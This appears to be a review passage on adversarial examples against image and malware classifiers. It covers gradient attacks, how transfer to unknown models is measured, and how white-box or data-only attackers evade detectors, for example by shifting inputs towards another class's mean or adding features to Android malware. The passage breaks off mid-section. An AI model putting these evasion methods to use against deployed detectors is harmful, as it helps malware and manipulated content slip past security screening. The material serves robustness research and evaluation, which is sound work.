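# Why adversarial examples often fail to transfer to unknown models, and when knowing the training data is enough to evade a detector

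## Adversarial examples, source models and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For example, a person may see no difference between a photograph and its changed copy, while an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the copy another label, often with high confidence. The easiest way to find such a change is to compute it from the model's own parameters. Outsiders usually don't have access to those, so they compute the change on a different model and hope it also works on the one they are attacking. It sometimes does, but it often fails.

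### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, its pixel values) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logits together are written Z(x). In most neural networks, a final softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. For example, softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

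The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct class is y. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. A training algorithm computes how the loss depends on the parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss depends on the input. The result is the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y), which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

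The size of the change to an input is measured by a norm of the perturbation δ, where the adversarial example is x′ = x + δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. A value of ε means little without the norm and the pixel scale. For example, an ε of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. Neither norm matches human perception exactly.

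An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen beforehand. The two are the same when there are only two classes, because only one wrong class exists. This is the common case in security, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020).

### Three ways to compute the perturbation

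Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It maximises the loss under an L∞ budget, on the assumption that the loss is a straight-line function of the input near x:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, so every pixel is brightened or darkened by the full ε, whichever raises the loss.

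A linear classifier with three features illustrates an FGSM step. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1, where a positive score means class A and a negative one class B. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) belongs to A, and the classifier labels it correctly, with a score of 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. The loss for class A is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as the score falls. Its gradient at this input is (−0.76, 0.38, −1.13), with signs (−, +, −), so an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). The new score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.1, and the classifier now labels the input B, although each feature changed by only 0.1.

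The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1 + 3. No other change within the budget lowers it further, so FGSM is exact for a linear model. Because this sum grows with the number of features, imperceptible changes can be enough. With 784 features of the same average absolute weight, an ε below 0.0004 would move the score by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. With ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99 percent.

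A deep network is not linear, and its gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient at each one:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

The clip operation returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. With α = 1 on the 0–255 scale and ε = 8, their rule gives ten steps. They called this the basic iterative method, now commonly known as I-FGSM. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, distinguishes single-step attacks, which compute one gradient, from iterative attacks, which compute many. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, FGSM produced error rates of roughly 63 to 69 percent for ε from 2 to 32.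 An iterative attack that pushed each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability could raise the error rate above 99 percent.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from a random point inside the budget and projected the result back onto the set of allowed inputs after each step. Under an L∞ budget, this projection is the clip operation. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. Their evidence concerns the model whose gradients the attacker has, and an input with very high loss on that model need not have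 very high loss on another.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the loss. A minimum-distortion attack like theirs fixes the outcome, a wrong class t, and searches for the smallest change that brings it about. In its L2 form the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

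f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

while keeping every pixel value valid. The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, so it is positive as long as some other class leads and negative once t leads. The constant c sets the weight of success against smallness, and a binary search looks for the smallest c that still works.

The parameter κ is the confidence margin, which sets how far t's logit must exceed the next highest before the attack stops trying to widen the gap. Suppose t has a logit of 5 and the runner-up has 4, so the runner-up's logit minus t's is −1. If κ is 0, f is already at its minimum and the search only shrinks the perturbation. If κ is 20, the search keeps widening the lead until it reaches 20, which generally requires a larger perturbation. The margin also affects transfer, as a later section explains.

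Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a way of training networks that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation had left the adversarial examples in place, but the earlier attacks had failed because the distilled networks' gradients had shrunk almost to zero. The attack is still used to test defences. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says that it is more powerful than FGSM, takes more computation, and is often the stronger benchmark.

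Minor pixel-level changes can still systematically fool state-of-the-art image classifiers, according to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision. Researchers are still studying how to measure a given model's vulnerability. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of evaluation with PGD, repeats the warning that FGSM underestimates the worst case.

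### Source model, target model and transfer

All three attacks need the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. A white-box attacker knows the parameters of the model under attack. A black-box attacker doesn't, but may know a good deal else, such as the training data. A black-box attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a second model that they hold, called the source model (many papers write "surrogate" or "substitute"), and use the result to try to fool the target model. An adversarial example transfers if it was made on the source model and also fools the target model.

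Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported in the same paper that some of these inputs transfer, meaning that they fool more than one network. They split the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two separate halves and trained networks on each. For every test image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled one network, then tested the perturbed image on the others. Networks trained on the other half misclassified 5 to 8 percent of these images. That is a small increase, since they also misclassified about 2 percent of the unchanged images and 2 to 3 percent of images with random noise of the same size.

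Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged each perturbation from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 without changing its direction. The error between networks trained on separate halves of the data rose to between 22 and 50 percent. Random noise of the enlarged size still caused less than 3 percent error, so size alone cannot explain the gap. Something in the direction of the perturbations carried over between networks that had no training image in common.

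Goodfellow and colleagues also found that FGSM examples transferred unequally between two MNIST networks, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on adversarial examples as well. Examples made on the ordinary network caused a 19.6 percent error rate on the adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9 percent error rate on the ordinary one. Transfer can therefore depend on which of the two models is the source.

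In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a system that, unlike those in the two papers above, belonged to someone else. It was a neural network that the company MetaMind trained and hosted for them online. They could only send it inputs and read the labels it returned. They generated synthetic images, had the network label them, trained a source model on the results, and used that model to make adversarial examples. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 percent of these examples.

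In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five kinds of model on MNIST, from logistic regression to deep networks, and tested each one's adversarial examples on the others. A decision tree misclassified 87.42 percent of the examples made for logistic regression. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82 and 38.27 percent depending on the source model. Transfer therefore varied widely even within one experiment on an easy dataset. The high figure for MetaMind is also partly due to the attackers being able to query the target and fit their source model to its outputs, which an attacker who only knows the training data cannot do.

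### Two things called a detector

Research on adversarial examples uses the word "detector" for two different things, and they set the attacker different tasks.

A content detector is a classifier that detects things such as malware, deepfakes or edited photographs. A malware detector, for instance, classifies a program file as "benign" or "malware". To evade it, the attacker changes a malicious file so that the file still works but the detector classifies it as "benign". The attacker has only one model to fool, and the points above about source, target and transfer apply directly, although the limits on changing a program file differ from a pixel budget.

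An adversarial-input detector guards a classifier by flagging inputs that look as if somebody has tampered with them. Researchers turned to such detectors when attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly kept failing. One early design, by Gong and colleagues, is a separate network trained to distinguish natural images from attacked copies of them. To succeed, an attacker needs joint evasion, which means finding one input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

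Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how a white-box attacker can fool a classifier and its detector together. They combined the classifier's N classes and the detector's verdict into a single function with N + 1 classes, in which the extra class scores highest whenever the detector would flag the input. They then ran their minimum-distortion attack on this function, targeting one of the original wrong classes. Against the detector by Gong and colleagues on MNIST, the attack always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the classifier alone. The same detector had caught 98 percent of adversarial examples made to fool only the classifier. For an attacker who has neither model's parameters, evading both is harder than fooling the classifier alone, because the same perturbation has to transfer to both.

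Two rates describe how well either kind of detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of malware that a malware detector flags, or the share of attacked inputs that an adversarial-input detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those that score above a threshold, so an operator can raise the true-positive rate by lowering the threshold, but this also raises the false-positive rate.

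A true-positive rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a detector. When Carlini and Wagner tested Gong's design and a similar one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the true-positive rate was 70 percent and the false-positive rate was 40 percent. If one input in a hundred is an attack, then out of 10,000 inputs such a detector flags 70 of the 100 attacks and 3,960 of the 9,900 natural inputs, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged inputs are attacks.

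## How transfer is measured, and the first comparison of single-step and iterative attacks

Most results in the previous section are error rates, meaning the share of altered images that the target model got wrong. Many papers instead report a transfer rate, which is the same share computed only over images that fooled the source model. The two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders, so a claim that one attack "transfers better" than another means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

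### What counts as a success

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images with each of two attacks. Attack P fools the source model on 400 images, and 240 of those also fool the target. Attack Q fools the source on 900 images, and 360 of those also fool the target. Neither attack fools the target on any other image. P has the higher transfer rate (60 percent versus 40 percent), but Q fools the target on a larger share of all 1,000 images (36 percent versus 24 percent).

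In symbols, let n be the number of altered images. Let S be the set of images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and misclassifies after it, and T the set that the target model misclassifies after the attack. Then

transfer rate = |S ∩ T| / |S|

raw error rate = |T| / n

Which of these measures matters depends on what the attacker can do. As Kurakin and colleagues pointed out, if an attacker tests each altered image on the source model and sends only the ones that fool it, the attack's success rate is the transfer rate. If the attacker sends every altered image, it is the raw error rate.

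The names vary from paper to paper. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the transfer rate the "fooling rate". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), another survey, defines the "attack success rate" between two models as the share of all images that both misclassify, which would be 24 percent for P and 36 percent for Q. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis, objects to such joint measures because they also depend on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the source. That is a good reason to prefer the transfer rate for studying transfer itself, though the joint figure may still be useful for estimating how much damage an attack would do.

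Target models also make mistakes on unaltered images. A third measure, the error above clean, accounts for this by subtracting a model's clean error (its error rate on unaltered images) from its error under attack. If the clean error is 22 percent and the error under attack is 32 percent, the attack has added only 10 percentage points.

Researchers can also deal with clean errors by excluding images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used only images that every model they tested classified correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only the manipulated images that the target detector caught before the attack, whether or not the attack fools the source. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) sets the strictest condition, requiring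 an image to be an adversarial example for the source and also become one for the target. Kurakin and colleagues' transfer rate excludes images that the source misclassified before the attack but keeps those that only the target misclassified, so it somewhat overstates transfer.

### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

All of these measures can count either untargeted or targeted success. On datasets with many classes the difference is enormous.

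Liu and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks on 100 images, using an attack that ran for 100 steps. When untargeted examples were made on one network, the other networks classified between 5 and 39 percent of them correctly, depending on the pair. When the examples were targeted, the source network output the chosen class every time, but the other networks output that class for only 0 to 4 percent of the images.

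Liu and colleagues also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a company that sells image classification online. Of the 100 examples made on a single network, VGG-16, 57 percent received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2 percent received a label close to the chosen one. The researchers judged this by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's. Whether the attack was fairly successful or failed almost completely therefore depends on the measure.

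Later attacks narrowed this gap but did not close it. In a 1,000-class test, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) transferred targeted examples from one ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, to another, VGG-19. The strongest existing attack in the test achieved 48.6 percent error and 1.4 percent targeted success. One variant of the paper's new attack, which alters the source network's intermediate features, achieved 91.9 percent error and 21.7 percent targeted success. Another variant achieved less error, 81.2 percent, but more targeted success, 29.0 percent, so the better choice depends on whether the attacker needs a particular class.

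Competitors in a 2017 contest had the same problem. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that one team's untargeted examples transferred to many undefended networks at rates close to or above 90 percent, but the team concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well.

### The 2016 comparison

The belief that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones goes back largely to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Kurakin and colleagues trained four ImageNet networks from scratch. Models A and B were Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time, with different random starting parameters and orders of training images. Model C was an Inception v3 with another activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input), and model D was the newer Inception v4. Using each network in turn as the source model, they altered 1,000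 randomly chosen test images and ran the altered images through all four networks.

Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks, all with an L∞ budget of ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale: FGSM, the basic iterative method (I-FGSM), and the iterative least-likely-class method, which moves towards the class to which the source model assigns the lowest probability. Both iterative methods took 20 steps. The researchers counted any wrong answer as a success for all three attacks, even though the last one aims at a particular class.

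The table gives the results, in percent, for examples made on A and tested on B. A top-1 error means the model's first choice is wrong, and a top-5 error means the correct class is not among its five highest-scoring classes. The last column subtracts a clean error of about 22 percent for top-1 and 6 percent for top-5.

| Attack | Error on A | Transfer rate, A to B | Raw error on B | Error on B above clean |
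|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top-1** | | | | |
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Basic iterative | 78 | 46 | 51 | 29 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100 | 13 | 32 | 10 |
| **Top-5** | | | | |
| FGSM | 46 | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| Basic iterative | 76 | 15 | 17 | 11 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 94 | 8 | 12 | 6 |

FGSM beats the basic iterative method by 10 points on top-1 transfer rate but by only one point on top-1 raw error. That one point is ten images out of 1,000 and could easily be chance.

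The attacks' different error rates on A account for most of the discrepancy. Both rates include the roughly 22 percent of images that A misclassified before any attack, so FGSM newly fooled A on about 43 percent of the images and the basic iterative method on about 56 percent. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives 0.43 × 0.56 ≈ 24 percent of all images for FGSM and 0.56 × 0.46 ≈ 26 percent for the basic iterative method. These rough estimates suggest that the two attacks fooled both models on about the same number of images. FGSM has the higher transfer rate because its denominator, the number of images that newly fooled A, is smaller.

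The images in that smaller set may also be easier to misclassify. If one crude step is enough to fool A on an image, B is probably easy to fool on it too. The extra images on which only the iterative attack fools A are probably harder, and they lower that attack's transfer rate. A fairer test would compare the attacks on images where both fool A, but the published tables do not allow this.

FGSM does transfer better when measured by top-5 error. The same estimate, with a clean error of 6 percent, gives 0.40 × 0.50 = 20 percent of all images for FGSM and 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 11 percent for the basic iterative method. Easier images can't explain this difference, because the iterative attack fooled A on far more images and still fooled B on fewer of them. The raw errors also differ, at 28 percent for FGSM and 17 percent for the iterative method. More than half of B's top-1 errors under FGSM were also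 top-5 errors, compared with only a third under the iterative method, which typically left the correct class in B's top five.

A and B are also the pair on which the two attacks differ least. Over all twelve pairs of different models, FGSM leads by 10 to 21 points in top-1 transfer rate, with an average of about 15, and by 1 to 10 points in top-1 raw error, with an average of less than 5.

Even this lead may come partly from FGSM's larger perturbations. Both attacks have an L∞ budget of 16, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full amount. Under the basic iterative method, a pixel moves that far only if nearly all of its 20 steps go in the same direction, so the perturbation usually has a smaller L2 norm. Liu and colleagues instead compared attacks at about the same root-mean-square change per pixel. After a single step along the gradient itself, without taking signs, the other networks still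 classified an average of about 18 percent of images correctly, compared with about 20 percent after the 100-step attack. FGSM transferred worse than either. The ranking of the attacks can therefore depend on which norm is used to match the size of their perturbations.

### Two changes at once

In the 2016 tables, the iterative least-likely-class method has a transfer rate of 13 percent, compared with 56 percent for FGSM. But the attacks differ in two ways, since the iterative method takes 20 steps instead of one and aims at a particular class instead of only moving away from the correct one. Kurakin and colleagues used a single-step version of the least-likely-class attack to train more robust models, but left it out of their transfer tables.

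*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports the missing figures, using 10,000 images and nearly the same budget. The next table compares its raw top-1 error rates for the single-step least-likely-class attack with the 2016 results for models A and D, in percent.

| Attack | Inception v3 to v4 | Inception v4 to v3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45 | 47 |
| Basic iterative | 42 | 43 |
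| Single-step least-likely-class | 39 | 44 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 27 | 30 |

The comparison is rough, since the two papers used different samples of images and different trained copies of the networks. Still, taking many steps lowers the transfer rate by only 3 or 4 points when the attack moves away from the correct class, and aiming at the least likely class lowers it by only 3 to 6 points when the attack takes a single step. Taking many steps towards the least likely class lowers it by 12 to 14 points compared with taking one. The 13 percent transfer rate is therefore poor evidence about iterative attacks in general. The fairer comparison is between FGSM and the basic iterative method, which differ by only 3 or 4 points.

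### The effect of the budget, and a proposed explanation

Kurakin and colleagues also varied ε, using two Inception v3 networks with different starting parameters. The transfer rate rose with ε for every attack. When ε went from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1 percent, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20 percent. An attacker who tested only on the source model would therefore see little reason to use the larger perturbation.

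They noticed that the attacks that most often fooled the source network transferred least, and suggested, without testing it, that iterative attacks may overfit to that network's parameters. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) later found that I-FGSM's success on other models gradually declined as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on single-step adversarial examples. At ε = 16, it classified 74 percent of new single-step examples correctly, compared with 30 percent for an ordinary network. Iterative attacks still fooled it almost every time, but because iterative examples rarely transferred, the researchers expected the network to have some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

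Tramèr and colleagues showed that this protection was weaker than it looked. The trained network's error rate was 26.6 percent on single-step least-likely-class examples computed on the network itself, but 36.3 percent on those transferred from an ordinary Inception v4. Training had distorted the network's gradients near the data, so another model's gradients produced a more effective attack. A model's error can therefore be higher under a transferred attack than under the same attack in a white-box setting, and a test of transfer has to measure both.

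### Relying on success rates alone

Work since 2025 has criticised researchers for relying too heavily on a single success rate. That rate can depend on choices that are easy to overlook, such as how many iterations an attack runs. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box evaluations, noted that researchers usually run untargeted attacks for 10 iterations, whether or not the success rate has stopped rising. It found that most targeted attacks did better with 100 iterations than with 40. More iterations do not always help, and the review recommended continuing until the success rate levels off.

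The choice of source model matters too. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no test can cover every source model an attacker might use. They propose testing with at least one source that resembles the target and at least one that does not, measuring resemblance by how similar the networks' internal activations are on the same inputs. This seems sensible, but they report no experiment showing that it predicts real attacks better.

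Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how much the usual settings can inflate results. They made examples on a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and tested them on three newer image classifiers, using only images that all the models classified correctly. Under the common protocol, with untargeted attacks and ε = 16/255 (the same budget as in 2016), the best of seven attacks succeeded on an average of 71.9 percent of images. The best average fell to 14.3 percent when ε was 4/255, to 11.7 percent when ε stayed at 16/255 but the attack had to produce a chosen class, and to 0.3 percent with both restrictions. In every setting, the best attack still fooled the ResNet-50 on at least 95 percent of images, so the optimisation had not failed.

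Wang and colleagues suspect that large perturbations often succeed by damaging the image in a way that would confuse any model, rather than by exploiting a weakness that the two models share. The drop from 71.9 to 14.3 percent doesn't show whether they are right, because a smaller budget would also weaken an attack on a shared weakness. Ordinary PGD with the larger budget succeeded on only 6.2 percent of images, so a perturbation of that size is not enough by itself. But when they computed the PGD examples on a newer network trained to resist attacks, the average rose to 78.5 percent. A success rate reported for "PGD at ε = 16/255" can therefore vary widely depending on the source network.

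In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that success is nearly unrelated to the size of the perturbation. They ran seven attacks on medical images with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, in 3,500 combinations of dataset, models, attack and budget. The correlation between success rate and the L2 norm of the perturbation was 0.03. Attacks transferred between convolutional networks succeeded on 75.5 to 79.0 percent of images across the range of budgets.

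This contradicts both the 2016 result and that of Wang and colleagues, probably because of how Curl and colleagues counted successes. They took networks trained on ImageNet, did not train them further on the medical images, and counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. One of their datasets has nine classes, so a classifier guessing at random would be wrong 89 percent of the time without any attack. Their success rate barely changed when the perturbation budget grew sixteenfold, which suggests that most of the errors were probably there before the attack. Their advice to report the size and visibility of perturbations alongside the success rate is still sound.

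## Why some perturbations carry over between models and others do not

A perturbation computed on a source model fools the target only if it also raises the target's loss. For small perturbations, the increase depends on how steeply the target's loss can rise at that input and how closely the source's gradient aligns with the target's. This follows from calculus, but researchers still disagree about why two separately trained models should have similar gradients.

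### The first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treated the target's loss as a straight-line function near the input. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at x, and ĝ the gradient of the source's loss at the same input. For a small perturbation δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · g

where the dot product δ · g multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε who makes the same approximation on the source model spends the whole budget along the source's gradient, so δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂. Substituting this into the first formula gives

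increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

cos θ = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂)

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, and its cosine is the gradient alignment. The alignment is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a white-box attacker the source is the target, so the alignment is 1 and the increase is ε‖g‖₂. The alignment is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that an attacker achieves when working from another model.

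Suppose the budget ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has size 4 and the alignment is 0.2. The transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.4, while a white-box perturbation would raise it by 2.0. If the target has two classes and gives the correct one a probability of 0.8, its loss starts at 0.22. The transferred perturbation lowers that probability to 0.54, so the target still answers correctly, while the white-box perturbation lowers it to 0.11. With a budget of 0.6, the transferred perturbation would lower it to just under 0.5 and the attack would succeed, which helps explain why transfer rates rise with the budget.

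An alignment of 0.2 is far more than chance would produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.02. Random noise of the same length would typically change the loss in the example by only about 0.04, and would lower it as often as raise it. This is why random noise had little effect in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment.

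Changing a single training setting can remove most of the alignment between two models that do the same task. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) measured alignment on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, between one fixed source network and targets trained with a range of learning rates (the learning rate sets how large a step each training update takes). The median alignment was around 0.25 at higher learning rates and eventually approached 0 as the rate changed.

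For an L∞ attack such as FGSM, the increase in the target's loss is ε · sign(ĝ) · g, where ĝ is the surrogate's gradient and g is the target's. The white-box maximum is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. The increase therefore depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with more weight on the pixels to which the target is most sensitive. Both versions of the formula become less reliable as the perturbation grows.

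### Three factors, and the evidence for them

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer: the size of the target's gradient, the gradient alignment, and the variability of the source's loss. They define variability as the variance of the source's loss at a given input when the source is trained on different samples of the same kind of data. Variability doesn't appear in the formula, but they include it because an attacker searches for a peak in the source's loss, and if the peaks move whenever the training sample changes, the one the attacker finds is unlikely to exist in the target's loss.

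The researchers tested this by training models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target model and 5,900 others for each source model. They used six kinds of classifier, including linear models, random forests and small neural networks, and trained a simpler and a more complex version of each. They made most of the simpler versions by strengthening regularisation, which penalises complicated functions during training.

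Among the classifiers with gradients, the simpler version of each kind had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Simpler source models also had less variable losses, and their adversarial examples transferred better on average. This held even when the source models had only a fifth of the training images. When two models had more closely aligned gradients, their perturbations were more similar, and the transferred attack caused an error rate closer to that of a white-box attack.

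The researchers then repeated the tests on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. An attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the app would still work. The main findings held except for random forests, which are large sets of decision trees that vote. Examples made on other models had easily fooled them on the digits. One tree, for instance, distinguished an 8 from a 9 by checking whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust on the apps, because changing a few features rarely affects all the trees. Transfer therefore also depends on which changes the attacker can make.

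Gradient size and loss variability are only useful for ranking models of the same kind. For example, the more complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Alignment allows comparisons between different kinds of source model, but computing it requires the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The neural networks in these experiments were very small, with two hidden layers of 50 or 200 units, so the results are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size in modern models.

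### Near-linear models

The formula doesn't explain why separately trained models have aligned gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the gradients align because the models are all nearly linear. They argued that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The gradient at an input then predicts the loss fairly well for some distance around it, so any sufficiently large perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient will work. Adversarial examples should therefore fill broad regions of the input space instead of tiny pockets.

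The next premise is that each network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of the data learn roughly the same weights, since otherwise they would not do well on new inputs. A linear classifier's gradient points along its weights, so these classifiers have aligned gradients, and so do networks that resemble them.

To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep MNIST network and checked whether simpler classifiers made the same mistakes. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The figure was 54.3 percent for a radial basis function network, a far from linear model that responds to how close an input is to stored patterns. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would produce a match 11 percent of the time.

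These figures suggest that linear behaviour explains a good part of transfer on MNIST. But models would share some mistakes anyway because some digits look alike, so a distorted 4 is more likely to be mistaken for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes. The hypothesis also fits ImageNet less well. If ImageNet networks all resembled one linear classifier, a perturbation designed to make one network predict a chosen class should often make others predict it too, but in Liu and colleagues' test it almost never did.

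### Shared directions, and a case without them

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines how many independent directions fool a model at a given input, and how many of those also fool a second model. It proves that if a perturbation needs an alignment of α with the gradient to fool the model, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can have that alignment (rounded down, and never more than the number of input dimensions). An alignment of 0.2 allows 25 such directions, and an alignment of 0.5 allows 4. When a small alignment is enough, the model is therefore vulnerable in many directions, and two models with more such directions are more likely to share some.

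They tested two fully connected MNIST networks with perturbations of L2 length up to 5 and found an average of about 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random combinations of these directions fooled the source in 99 percent of cases and the target in 89 percent. For two convolutional networks, the type more common in image recognition, they found only about 15 directions that fooled the source, of which 2 also fooled the target.

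This does not explain why the overlap exists. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, and two randomly placed 44-dimensional subspaces of that space would have no direction in common, so something other than chance must align the models' vulnerable directions.

The data partly explains why some perturbations transfer. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues built perturbations without a source model. They computed the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, then shifted each image in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. A shift of L2 length 4, which leaves a faint trace of the other digit in some images, reduced accuracy from 98.2 to 39 percent for a linear model and from 99.3 to 43 percent for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9 to 76 percent. The same method worked on Android apps, where changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features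 on average reduced accuracy from over 94 percent to 65 percent for a linear model and 72 percent for a neural network. An attacker who has only the training data can therefore find a direction that reduces the accuracy of several kinds of model.

But Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case in which transfer fails completely. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98 percent accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60 percent of the time. Then they altered two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing negative values. In a 3 the two pixels had opposite signs, and in a 7 they had the same sign. (This is the XOR function of logic, which depends on whether two values differ.)

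The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model relied on this product because it can multiply pixels. A linear model can't, and neither pixel predicts anything by itself, so it kept using the rest of the image. Both models were still easy to fool, but by different small perturbations. Changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and an ordinary gradient attack on the linear model fooled only the linear one.

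The dataset is artificial, and the researchers leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. Still, the case disproves the claim that adversarial examples must transfer between any two accurate but fragile models. The two models had the same training data and input features and differed only in what they could learn from them.

### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to patterns in the data that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

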